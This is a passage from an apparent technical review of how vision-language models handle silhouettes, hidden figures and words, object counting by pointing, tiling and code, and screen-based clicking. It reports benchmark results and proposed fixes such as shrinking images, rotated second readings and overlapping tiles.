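Correct answers would score only 81.8%, because some of the ready-made regions cross the edge of an object. GPT-4o scored another 23 points lower because of its own misjudgments, and an inability to draw can't explain that loss because the regions were already drawn. These models are old, and repeating the procedure with Gemini 4 Argon would help show how much of its remaining error on MarrBench comes from misjudging what belongs to an object.

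### How the models' errors differ from people's

People also make mistakes when they group parts into wholes, so another question is whether models fail on the same pictures. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared existing data on people with 45 vision models: 15 encoders, seven small open VLMs, and 23 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The four tasks were naming an object from its black silhouette, picking the odd one out of three colours, doing the same with three objects, and counting the differently coloured groups of points in a scatterplot.

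| Task | Best open VLM (%) | Best commercial model (%) | Reference point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouettes, correct | 82.5 | 85.1 | people: 71.9% |
| Odd colour, same choice as people | 45.0 | 76.7 | always choosing one position: 35% |
| Odd object, same choice as people | 38.6 | 56.2 | people repeating the test: 86.3% |
| Colour groups, correct count | 50.0 | 75.0 | no comparable data on people |

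Models did best on silhouettes, where 34 of the 45 were more accurate than people. This task tests whether a model can recognise an object from its outline. Because a silhouette already separates the figure from the ground, a model can do well on the task and still fail to find or accurately trace an object's outline in a picture.

Counting colour groups produced the widest spread in accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro was right for 75% of the 40 scatterplots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none. A probe on the encoder BEiT got 92.5%. However, the researchers had trained the probe on other scatterplots, while the VLMs received only the question.

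To compare errors on silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi used a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*obs is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and *c*exp is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 72% of the time would match on about 60% of pictures by chance. If they match on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489.

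Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four reached the human level of error consistency: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The other 30 also tended to miss silhouettes that people find hard, but less consistently, with a median error consistency of 78% of the human level. More accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 got 65 of the 80 silhouettes right and Opus 4.6 got 62, but the newer model's error consistency was only 0.329. The values for individual models are imprecise because there were only 80 pictures, but overall, a picture's difficulty for people only partly predicts whether a model will get it right.

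## Hidden figures and hidden words

Hidden figures are much harder to separate from their background than silhouettes, and a picture can hide one in two ways. An embedded figure is part of a larger pattern, which the viewer has to ignore to see the figure. Other pictures arrange many small things into one large shape, such as a word made of roofs and trees, and the viewer has to ignore the individual things to see it.

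In people, finding embedded figures and tending to see the overall shape seem to be separate. *Superior Disembedding in Children with ASD* describes a 2009 study in which 90 people took a wide range of visual tests. Only two clear factors emerged from their scores, one for each. A model may therefore be good at one and bad at the other.

### Shapes inside line patterns

The Leuven Embedded Figures Test shows a simple line shape above three complex figures, one of which contains it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. People have three seconds to choose, according to *Figure disembedding facility and reduced left visual field bias are linked to the social dimension of autistic traits*. The test uses 16 shapes at four levels of difficulty, which depend on the share of the shape's lines that continue into the surrounding pattern. *The Relation Between Autistic Traits, the Degree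 of Synaesthesia, and Local/Global Visual Perception* gives the average shares as 0%, 34%, 64% and 100%, from easiest to hardest.

Continued lines hide a shape by disguising its corners. A triangle's corners are easy to see when its sides end there, but if the sides run on, good continuation makes each corner look like a crossing of two long lines. The triangle is as large and sharp as before, so enlarging the picture probably wouldn't help much, though it can reveal details like the stripes on a small shoe.

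Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced VisFactor in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*. The benchmark adapts 20 visual tests from a 1976 battery designed for people. In the original hidden-figures test, people choose which of five simple shapes is hidden in a complex pattern. VisFactor instead asks a separate yes-or-no question about each shape and gives credit only if all five answers are correct. Random answers would achieve this 3.13% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that always answered "no" would get four of the five questions right and still score zero.

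The hidden-patterns test uses smaller patterns, again in sets of five, and the chance of guessing a whole set correctly is 3.13%. Three other tests require the viewer to complete something from fragments, and guessing almost never succeeds on them. A 2026 revision of the study covers 39 models, none of which could use tools.

| VisFactor test | GPT-5.1 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Best of 39 models (%) | Students (%) |
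| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden figures | 0 | 25 | 25 | about 64 |
| Hidden patterns | 18.8 | 70 | 81.2 | 56.7 |
| Words with parts of the letters missing | 6 | 6 | 22 | 76.7 |
| Incomplete drawings of objects | 20 | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| Objects behind visual noise | 16.7 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 75 |

(The students' score on hidden figures is an estimate based on their average over all 20 tests.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on hidden patterns, beat the students by 24 points. Hidden figures remained hard for every model, and the size of the pattern seems to be a large part of why. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that generates new hidden-figure questions on grids of different sizes. GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% on the easy version, 25% on the version most like the original and 6.3% on the hard one, so it can do the task when there are few lines to check. A larger pattern has more places where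 the shape could be and more near matches, and one wrong answer out of five loses the credit.

Reading hidden words can also depend on small details, as the words with missing parts show. In "women", for example, models read the "w" as a "v" and the "n" as an "r" because they missed the short strokes that distinguish these letters.

Researchers also used the Leuven test in a study of 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, described in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026). They gave the models 51 tests of the kind a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The models were excellent at recognising familiar objects, but each scored more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults on 16 to 18 of the tests. Clinicians would treat scores that low as a sign of impairment.

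The models' clearest deficits were in judging simple features such as line length, separating overlapping shapes, and recognising shapes from unusual cues such as texture. The researchers grouped the Leuven test with other tests of abstract shapes. Relative to people, the models did not do significantly worse on this group than on recognising ordinary objects. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that models struggle with overlapping shapes than that they struggle with embedded figures.

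Katherine Storrs, the study's senior author, suggests that training data has many captions that name objects but fewer that precisely describe the size, shape and position of lines, according to the University of Auckland. If she is right, captions tend to leave out these details, as they do exact counts.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits this explanation. They showed models a chart of 80 pictures, each next to a number, and asked for the number next to one of them. With ordinary objects, GPT-4.1 was right 92.9% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 85.7%. With abstract line patterns, their scores fell to 33.3% and 9.5%. Strange but nameable pictures, such as a horse on the moon, caused no such drop, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the low scores.

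### Words and animals inside scenes

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests whether models can see a whole made of scattered or distorted parts. It has 2,813 test pictures in 12 families and 800 ordinary photographs of animals for comparison.

For three of the families, the researchers gave an image generator a hidden word, phrase or animal as a template, along with a description of an unrelated scene. The generator then arranged the parts of the scene to follow the template. In one picture, white ornaments on a park bench under cherry trees spell "Faith". In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that the elements of the scene also form letters or an animal at a large scale. They instruct it to view the picture "as if from a distance or while squinting" and ask which word, phrase or animal the picture shows.

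The 11 models averaged 18.68% across the 12 families, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample of the pictures. On the ordinary photographs, the models averaged 78.39%.

| What the viewer has to recognise | Average of 11 models (%) | Best model (%) | People (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal blended into a scene | 2.4 | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| English word in a scene | 4.6 | 8.4 | 82.9 |
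| English phrase in a scene | 10.0 | 17.5 | 88.6 |
| Animal drawn with text characters | 14.5 | 47.4 | 68.6 |
| Animal in sparse black-and-white contours | 76.6 | 88.2 | 71.4 |
| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 23.9 | 46.6 | 65.7 |
| Text split between letters and their shadow | 30.1 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| Mirrored text | 29.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 |
| Chinese text with missing strokes | 28.6 | 78.1 | 62.9 |
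| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easy | 0.2 | 1.0 | 62.9 |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, hard | 1.2 | 7.7 | 42.9 |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 3.2 | 7.9 | 57.1 |

The overall average is hard to interpret because it mixes several abilities. Three of the 12 families consist entirely of Chinese text, and two more are half Chinese. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read all 107 mirrored English sentences correctly but none of the mirrored Chinese phrases, so knowledge of the script matters a lot. Some models may also decline to name real people from portraits. The best model outscored people in four families.

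The scenes are the clearest evidence of a weakness. The blended animals were of only six kinds, in equal numbers, so a model that answered "cat" every time would have scored 16.7%. The models tested scored between 0.69% and 5.03%, even though the prompt said that the scene formed an animal. They still described the style of the scene correctly in more than 91% of cases.

The human scores are less precise than they look because each person answered only five questions per family. The 80% for blended animals is 28 correct answers out of 35, which is still far above the models' scores. To make the comparison fairer, Pu and colleagues also gave three models the same 60 questions that two of the people had answered. The people averaged 66.67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.00%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33% and GPT-5.5 18.33%.

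The researchers also built a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from programs, in which users see a three-by-three grid of pictures and must select every one that contains a given hidden word or animal. On 16 of these challenges, people averaged 66.07% and three models averaged 20.83%. The models succeeded only on the black-and-white contours.

### Contours and text characters

The black-and-white contours are the main exception to the models' poor results with hidden animals. To make these pictures, the researchers raised the contrast of animal photographs, reduced them to black and white, and deleted some of the pieces. Every model recognised more than half of the animals, and GLM-5V-Turbo beat people by 17 points.

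Six models did better on the contours than on the ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that the contours preserve the animal's overall shape while removing the texture, which may make the shape easier to isolate. However, they converted 800 photographs and kept only the 306 results that passed a check for recognisability and image quality. The animals in those 306 may have been easier to recognise even before conversion. Comparing each contour picture with its own source photograph would remove this bias.

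The animals drawn in text characters, which come from the same collection of photographs, are a more useful comparison. In these pictures, the density of letters and symbols forms the light and dark areas of the animal. People scored about the same on both kinds, with 71.4% for contours and 68.6% for characters, but the models' average fell from 76.6% to 14.5%.

In both cases, the viewer has to combine pieces spread across the whole picture, so a general inability to do that can't explain why models succeed with one and fail with the other. An obvious difference is that the character pictures are full of fine detail unrelated to the animal. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the contour pictures also have sharp edges along parts of the animal, which the character pictures lack.

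### Shrinking the picture

If fine detail hides the large shape from a model, removing the detail should reveal it. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested this in *SemVink* by shrinking pictures. They generated 112 scenes, half hiding a word and half an object, each between 512 and 1,440 pixels on one side. Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to identify what was hidden.

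No model found more than 5.36% of the hidden words or objects in the full-size pictures. Instructions to adjust the contrast or zoom out did not help, and neither did worked examples with shrunken pictures. Even when the question named the hidden thing, for instance by asking whether the picture contained a cat silhouette, no model got more than 10.71% right.

The researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels and repeated the questions. Every model identified between 91% and 100% of the hidden words and objects. The models could therefore recognize the words and objects when the pictures were small. Shrinking a picture adds no information, so the full-size versions must also have contained enough information to identify them.

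Li and colleagues explain that the many similar image tokens covering textured areas mask the hidden content. But shrinking a picture also reduces the distance, in tokens, between the parts of the hidden shape. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a word 384 pixels wide spans 12 tokens. In a thumbnail a quarter as wide, it spans three.

Models also have trouble combining information from distant parts of a picture. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on comparing two images, jumping from one target to the next, and following a continuous contour. The models barely beat guessing on two versions of these tasks that people find trivial. Shrinking an image could therefore help by bringing its parts closer together, even if the fine detail did no harm.

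Blurring would separate the two explanations, because it removes fine detail without moving anything closer together. Li and colleagues tried to imitate squinting by changing brightness and contrast and by enhancing edges, but these changes leave much of the detail in place. Almost all of these attempts failed.

The paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 come close to providing the missing test. This model resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels before dividing it into patches, so it enlarges a thumbnail again, and the hidden word covers as many tokens as it did in the original picture. The main difference is the lost detail. With thumbnails, LLaVA-1.5 still improved from 0% to 91% on words and from 0% to 98% on objects, so fine detail seems to have been the obstacle, at least for this model. The distance between parts could also affect newer models that give larger pictures more tokens. Testing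 them on a blurred picture at full size would show how much that distance matters.

Other vision networks also tend to favour local detail. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) describes pictures in which the top part of an object is flipped left to right. This disrupts the overall shape but leaves most local features intact. The flip makes people much worse at recognising the objects but typically has little effect on networks.

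Not every network has this tendency. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested networks on pairs of pictures that showed different objects but differed only in how the same local pieces were arranged. Some networks did well, but their performance collapsed when the researchers stopped distant parts of the picture from exchanging information inside them. A network that can use only small patches did no better than guessing.

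Some encoders can therefore represent large-scale shape, which is consistent with the figure-ground information that researchers have recovered from them with probes. Whether a VLM uses this information may depend on its training. Captions of a village scene would normally mention the roofs and trees, but rarely a word that the whole scene spells.

Shrinking images is impractical as a general fix because it destroys small text and other fine details, and because someone must first suspect that there is a hidden shape. Giving a model both the full picture and a thumbnail would keep the detail and use only a few extra tokens.

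### Why GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.1

OpenAI's newer models did not do better on GestaltBench. GPT-4o averaged 21.55% across the 12 families, GPT-5.1 22.25% and GPT-5.5 15.57%. More than half of the drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 comes from the animals drawn with text characters. GPT-5.1 recognised 143 of the 321 animals, and GPT-5.5 recognised three. GPT-5.5 also lost 20 points on coloured dots, 12 on contours and 11 on phrases in scenes, but gained about 4 points each on text with shadows and on portraits.

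Pu and colleagues don't give a cause. A general loss of visual ability is unlikely, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.1 on the ordinary photographs and much better on VisFactor. Within VisFactor, it improved greatly at finding a shape within a pattern, but not at all at completing words, drawings or objects from fragments. The fragment tests have only 20 to 50 questions each, so small differences mean little, but the lack of any improvement across 94 questions is consistent with the GestaltBench results.

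One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 processes pictures in finer detail. When a picture is made of text characters, a model with a coarse view would receive mostly grey areas in the shape of a cow, while a sharper view would give it thousands of legible symbols. This would also explain why LLaVA-Next, one of the weakest models overall, recognised 36% of these animals, while GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised none.

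The limit on response length is another possible cause. Pu and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per response. If that included GPT-5.5's hidden reasoning, the model may sometimes have run out before it answered. This would happen mostly with confusing pictures and rarely with ordinary photographs, which matches the pattern of losses. Rerunning GPT-5.5 with a higher limit would test this explanation, and giving it smaller copies of the pictures would test the other.

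The settings may have lowered other models' scores too. Each model had one attempt at each picture and no tools. None of the 11 models is from Anthropic, and none is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. A model that can run code could shrink a picture, just as models already use code to crop and enlarge pictures. Li and colleagues' results suggest that shrinking would reveal most of the words and animals hidden in scenes.

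## Counting by pointing, by parts and by code

Some fixes have the model write down intermediate results, such as the location of each object or a subtotal for each part of the picture, which a person or a program can check. After enlarging the picture, steering the model's vectors or retraining its output layer, the model still answers with a single number, and if that number is wrong, a reader can't tell from it which object the model missed.

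### Pointing at each object

The current form of counting by pointing comes from Molmo, one of the open models whose training data Kamath and colleagues examined. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) trained it to write a numbered point for each object before stating the total. The points are ordinary text, with coordinates from 0 to 100, and are listed from top to bottom and left to right. To teach this, they asked people to choose something in a picture, describe it and mark every instance of it, which produced 2.3 million questions with points for 223,000 pictures. They also included questions about things not in the picture, to teach the model when to give no points.

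To measure the effect on counting, they trained versions of Molmo only on pointing and counting data and varied what the model wrote. They tested these versions on CountBenchQA, which adds questions to the CountBench pictures, and on PixMo-Count, a harder set of photographs with 2 to 10 objects.

| What the model writes | CountBenchQA (%) | PixMo-Count (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total only | 87.9 | 80.2 |
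| Points, then total | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| Total, then points | 81.5 | 77.6 |
| Points in no fixed order, then total | 85.4 | 74.1 |
| Correct number of points in random places, then total | 85.9 | 76.3 |

Pointing to objects before giving a count raised accuracy on PixMo-Count by 6.1 points. The extra text can't explain the gain, because the model did worse with randomly placed points than with none. Pointing in a fixed order also mattered a lot, probably because a model working from top to bottom needs only its last point to find where to continue, while one with no fixed order has to compare each object with all its earlier points.

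Accuracy was almost the same, 85.4%, when a program counted the points instead of using the model's stated total. Most of the remaining errors were therefore probably in the points and not in the final number.

The largest Molmo scored 85.2% on the PixMo-Count test pictures, compared with 64.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the other models. This comparison favours Molmo, which had trained on 36,000 pictures collected in the same way. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Molmo's 8-billion-parameter successor scored 88.5%. GPT-5 scored 67.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 90.0%, so a small model that points can come close to one of the best general models of late 2025.

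Pointing helps more on some tests than on others. When Clark and colleagues trained small models to count things in videos, pointing before giving a count raised accuracy from 28.1% to 34.5% on their own benchmark, but only from 61.3% to 61.5% on BURST-VideoCount.

Models that can point to objects do not always do so when counting. Vo and colleagues tested three pointing models on the counting pictures in VLMBias, which include altered animals and logos. The models averaged 36.0% accuracy, well above the large commercial models, but pointed only about half the time when they had a choice. Pointing raised accuracy by 5.9 points on average.

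### Repeated points and points that never stop

A model that writes coordinates as text has to learn how numbers correspond to places in the picture. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, removed this step by letting the model select one of its image tokens. It points in three stages:

1. It scores all the image tokens and selects the best match, which narrows the location to a square of 28 by 28 pixels.
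2. It selects one of the four patches that make up that token, each 14 by 14 pixels.
3. It selects one of nine positions within the patch, which gives a precision of about 4.7 pixels.

The new model had an F1 score of 89.2% on PixMo-Points, a test of locating objects, compared with 85.2% for Molmo2. It scored 74.5% on the counting part of Point-Bench, another pointing test, compared with 71.4% for Molmo2 and 95.6% for people.

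The researchers also dealt with two common errors, one of which is pointing at the same object twice. They found that a second point in the same patch was almost always a repeat, so they blocked such points and prevented the model from going back to earlier tokens. The drawback is that two tiny objects in the same patch can now receive only one point.

The other error is continuing to point after the objects have run out. A model that has to select an image token will select one even if none fits. The researchers therefore added a "no more points" option that competes with the tokens. Without it, the share of video answers with far too many points (more than ten, and at least twice the true number) rose from 3.6% to 10.3%. The finished model still makes off-by-one errors when there are many objects, such as missing a single plate in one picture.

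### Numbered marks as a tool

Molmo's points exist only as text. Jia and colleagues tested whether models count better when they can see their marks on the picture. The model gives coordinates, and a simple program draws numbered dots there. The program returns the picture with a prompt to check for objects that have no mark or more than one, and the model can then add marks or answer. The program cannot detect objects, so every mark depends on the model's own vision.

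The marks helped four of nine models on PixMo-Count photographs, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was too large to attribute easily to chance. That model scored slightly higher, 81.1%, when it listed coordinates without seeing them drawn than it did with the marks. The marks did not clearly help any model on photographs with 8 to 80 objects, and they made four models clearly worse on pictures of dots.

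The marks do show how the models fail. The table gives the typical pointing error, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side, and the numbers of missed objects and stray marks per 100 objects. These figures come from the dots and the more crowded photographs.

| Model | Pointing error | Missed objects | Stray marks | PixMo-Count, no marks (%) | PixMo-Count, marks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
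| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 30.8 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 55.2 | 74.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 79.4 | 31.9 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5 made about 85 marks per 100 objects, and only 22 of them matched a new object. The other 78 objects counted as missed, but many of these misses may be due to misplaced marks rather than overlooked objects. If a mark lands too far from its object, it counts as a stray mark and the object counts as missed. Claude's stated total equalled the number of marks in only 51% of cases, so it often seems to have counted in some other way.

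To test whether models use their marks, the researchers secretly removed a correct mark or added one to an unmarked object. Models that pointed precisely changed their answers to match the altered marks. But models rarely corrected their own mistakes, even when the program showed them their marks and prompted them to check.

The order of counting affected some models too. Qwen3-VL-8B usually followed instructions to mark objects in reverse order, but its total then changed much more often than when it repeated the same order.

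### Training on totals or on locations

*Getting to the Point* fine-tuned four VLMs to count objects, either by stating the total directly or by first giving points that mark the objects' locations. On photographs, training with points improved accuracy by up to 11.9% over training with totals. On drawings, the two methods sometimes had similar averages, but the models trained with points were more stable as the number of objects rose.

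Training on locations gives the model more specific feedback, because a reward for the correct total misses omissions and duplicates that cancel out. Clark and colleagues instead train MolmoPoint on every point separately. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score for image token *i*, and *t* is the token that contains the next object, the training minimises

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

This penalty is small only when the correct token scores much higher than all the others. If the model gives 625 image tokens equal scores, the penalty is log 625, or about 6.4. It falls to about 0.1 when the correct token gets a 90% share.

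One advantage of rewarding totals is that nobody has to mark the objects. Such rewards barely improved Qwen3-VL's counting in the BabyVision experiment, but that was a small test on mixed puzzles and doesn't show what a large set of counting pictures could achieve. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same pictures, rewarding one for totals and the other for locations.

### Dividing the picture

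Models count small sets more reliably than large ones, so a program can divide a picture into parts, have the model count the objects in each part, and add up the results. This can go wrong when a border between parts cuts through an object.

Suppose an 800 by 800 pixel picture shows twelve buttons, each 60 pixels wide, and is divided into four equal tiles. Eleven buttons lie well inside a tile: three in the upper left, two in the upper right, three in the lower left and three in the lower right. The twelfth is centred 400 pixels from the left and 200 from the top, so the vertical border cuts it in half. The model's total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 if it counts each half as a button, and 11 if it ignores both halves.

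One correction is to make the tiles overlap by the width of a button, as Shi and colleagues recommend. The left tiles now end at pixel 430 and the right tiles begin at pixel 370, so the twelfth button appears whole in both upper tiles. The subtotals still add up to 13, and the numbers alone don't show which button is the duplicate. The model therefore has to give points as well:

- In the upper-left tile, it places the button at (400, 200).
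- In the upper-right tile, it places the button at (30, 200). That tile begins 370 pixels from the left, so the position in the full picture is (370 + 30, 200), which is again (400, 200).

The program treats points from different tiles as the same button if they are less than, say, 30 pixels apart. It removes the duplicate and counts 12 buttons. Small pointing errors don't change the count, but errors of more than 30 pixels would leave the duplicate in place. A larger limit would tolerate larger errors, but it could also merge two touching buttons, since their centres are only 60 pixels apart.

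### Cutting around the objects

The other correction is to bend the border. Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis (2026), in *LVLM-Count*, developed a method that does this in four steps:

1. A language model takes the name of the objects from the question, such as "brown eggs", and a detector finds the area that contains them.
2. The detector and the outlining program SAM produce an outline for each possible egg.
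3. A program looks for gaps between groups of eggs and plans a cut through each gap. If an egg is in the way, a path-finding algorithm leads the cut around it.
4. The VLM counts the eggs in each piece, without seeing the outlines, and the program adds up the answers.

In the button example, the cut would go around the twelfth button and leave it whole in, say, the upper-left piece. The subtotals would then be 4, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 12 with no duplicates to remove.

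The researchers tested the method on FSC-147 photographs, which average 56 objects each, and on Emoji-Count, where a model has to count one kind of icon, such as clocks showing half past two, among similar ones. They also tested specialised counting programs and a method that only counts SAM's outlines.

| Method | FSC-147 (average error, objects) | Emoji-Count (average error, objects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
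| GPT-4o | 25.57 | 23.57 |
| GPT-4o with LVLM-Count | 17.86 | 16.57 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 34.18 | 78.05 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B with LVLM-Count | 22.29 | 24.43 |
| GroundingREC (specialised) | 10.12 | 143.22 |
| CountGD (specialised) | 14.76 | 137.93 |
| Number of outlines | 44.14 | 82.47 |

The method also reduced GPT-4o's average error from 35.18 to 26.76 on photographs of penguins, many of which hide one another. Qharabagh and colleagues found that straight cuts could not adequately replace cuts that avoid the objects.

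A typical error of this method is to report objects in an empty piece. The detector uses a low threshold to miss as few objects as possible, so it sometimes selects areas with nothing to count. The VLM should return zero for these areas but occasionally returns another number.

Mistakes also accumulate across pieces. If a model counts each piece correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it has an 81% chance of counting four pieces all correctly, but only a 60% chance with ten. Splitting the count into pieces can therefore make large errors rarer without making the exact total reliable.

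### Detectors as counters

LVLM-Count already uses a program to outline the objects, so counting the outlines directly might be simpler. In such a count, as Owusu and Sheshappanavar describe it, a detector or segmenter proposes many boxes or outlines and gives each a confidence score. The program drops those that score below a threshold, removes overlapping ones, and counts the rest.

Both filters can cause errors. A low threshold admits things that aren't the target, and a high one misses faint or partly hidden objects. Removing overlaps prevents double counting but can also delete one of two nested spoons. The poor results for outlines in the table are partly due to the low threshold, which Qharabagh and colleagues chose to avoid cutting through objects rather than to count them.

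The specialised programs did much better than outlines on FSC-147, where they had trained on similar photographs, and much worse on Emoji-Count. Each of the 82 emoji pictures has about five kinds of icon, with roughly 40 of each kind. A program that counted every icon instead of just one kind would be wrong by about 160. The specialised programs were wrong by around 140, which suggests that they mostly ignored differences between kinds.

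A detector therefore works well for common objects with simple names. For "clocks that show half past two", it can find the clocks, but another model has to decide which ones show that time. Ordinary code can then easily count the clocks that model accepts.

### What code repairs

Measuring how much code helps requires separating errors in reading a picture from errors in calculating the answer. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, November 2026) does this with diagrams, most of which show a grid of numbered points joined by lines, with some lines missing. The task is to count certain structures in the diagram rather than objects in a photograph. These structures include paths from one corner to the opposite corner that visit no point twice, and spanning trees, which are ways to keep just enough lines to connect all the points without forming a loop. A drawing of only 4 by 5 points can have 200 such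 paths and 324,268 spanning trees.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its low reasoning setting and without code, had to list the lines it saw before answering each of 392 questions. It got 144 answers wrong, but in 115 of those cases its list was exactly right. It also failed the other 29 questions when given the correct list as text, so better reading alone would not have fixed those errors either.

Large answers were the main difficulty. Each tenfold increase in the correct answer cut the odds of an exact response by a factor of 2.4, and the model got only 2 of 292 questions right when the answer was a million or more. Telling it which theorem to use made little difference for most questions. It could usually identify a suitable method but could not carry out the calculation in its written reasoning.

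Code removed most of this problem. Accuracy rose from 63% to 93% when the model wrote a program containing the lines it had read and a computer ran it. Liu then used larger grids, from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points, and compared several conditions on 60 questions.

| Condition, larger grids | Correct answers out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Written reasoning, any model tested | 0 |
| Code from the picture | 6 |
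| Code from the picture, listing the lines first | 14 |
| Code from an exact list of the lines | 57 |

The model solved nearly every problem when given an exact list of the lines, so the remaining limit was how accurately it read the diagram. When a model answers by writing code, it typically goes wrong by misreading the diagram and then calculating correctly from that misreading. In the tests where the model listed the lines first, 28 programs for the larger grids gave wrong answers. All 28 contained an incorrect list, and 22 of them calculated the right answer for that list.

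For ordinary objects, the calculation is just addition, so code has less to repair. It can make sure the total matches the list of points and remove duplicates, but it can't add an apple that the model never marked.

### A second reading of a rotated copy

When the model read whole pictures of the larger grids, it missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. When Liu turned the picture by 90 degrees, the model missed the lines that were now horizontal. It read 13 of 24 grids exactly from a single view, but only 1 or 7 from crops, depending on how finely the program divided the picture.

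A better method was to have the model read the picture twice, once upright and once rotated. The program keeps whatever the two readings agree on. Where they disagree about a line, the model receives an enlarged crop of the two points and decides whether a line joins them. In the first trial, this took about nine crops per grid.

On 96 new grids, this method produced an exact list of lines for 86. Repeating the upright reading, with the same crop checks, produced only 57, because the two upright readings missed 113 of the same lines and, since they agreed, no crop check followed. An upright reading and one rotated by 90 degrees missed only 7 of the same lines. Rotating by 180 degrees also gave 86 exact lists, even though horizontal lines stay horizontal, so rotation helps by producing different mistakes rather than making difficult lines easier.

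The better lists led to better answers. Using code with these lists, the model solved 195 of 240 questions about the grids. It solved 66 when it wrote a program directly from the picture and 216 when it received the exact list. The method also helped with 48 large diagrams drawn to look like circuit boards, floor plans, transit maps and objects on a desk. The model read 13 of them exactly with one view and 35 with an added view rotated by 90 degrees.

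Liu did not test photographs, where comparing two readings would be harder. The points in the grids have printed numbers, so a program can tell when two readings refer to the same line. Apples in a bowl have no numbers, so a program would have to rotate the second set of points back and match them to the first by position, as it does with overlapping tiles. This would work only if the model pointed precisely enough to tell one apple from the next.

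## Agents that act from screenshots

A computer-use agent is a VLM that operates ordinary software by controlling a mouse and keyboard. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of these agents built on Qwen3.5, sets out the loop they follow:

1. A program captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, along with the user's request and a record of recent steps.
2. The model interprets the picture and chooses an action, such as ticking a checkbox.
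3. The model writes the action as text, including the coordinates of the place to click. Researchers call this step, from a description to a place on the screen, grounding.
4. The program performs the click and captures a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

NorthCUA's coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. On a screen *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, the pixel (*x*, *y*) becomes (1000*x*/*W*, 1000*y*/*H*). A 16-pixel checkbox on a 2560 by 1440 screen is about 6 units wide and 11 units high, so rounding to whole units shouldn't make a click miss it.

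A model can miss a click because it gives coordinates in the wrong units. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked models for pixel coordinates on images of 1024 by 768 pixels. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a 0-to-1,000 scale instead and scored 3.1%. When the researchers converted its answers to pixels, it scored 78.1%. A missed click therefore doesn't always mean that the model misperceived the screen.

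### Rows, windows and greyed-out buttons

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the seven expired invoices from a list on a 2560 by 1440 screen. Each row is 24 pixels high and starts with a 16-pixel checkbox. To save tokens, the program halves the width and height of the screenshot, which shrinks the checkbox to 8 pixels wide. If each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels, the checkbox fills one sixteenth of a token's area. Ten rows of the list are now 120 pixels high and span 3.75 rows of tokens.

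Two or three invoices therefore share each row of tokens, and models can lose count of objects that share tokens. Without the halving, the ten rows would span 7.5 rows of tokens, but the screenshot would take four times as many tokens. An agent that loses its place in the list may tick the wrong invoice or count seven ticked invoices when it has ticked eight. Some PointerBench questions test a related ability. They describe a spreadsheet cell by its position relative to another, so finding it generally requires counting rows or columns. UI-Venus-2-9B, a small model trained for screens, found at least 89% of ordinary cells and headers but only 3.0% of these relative targets.

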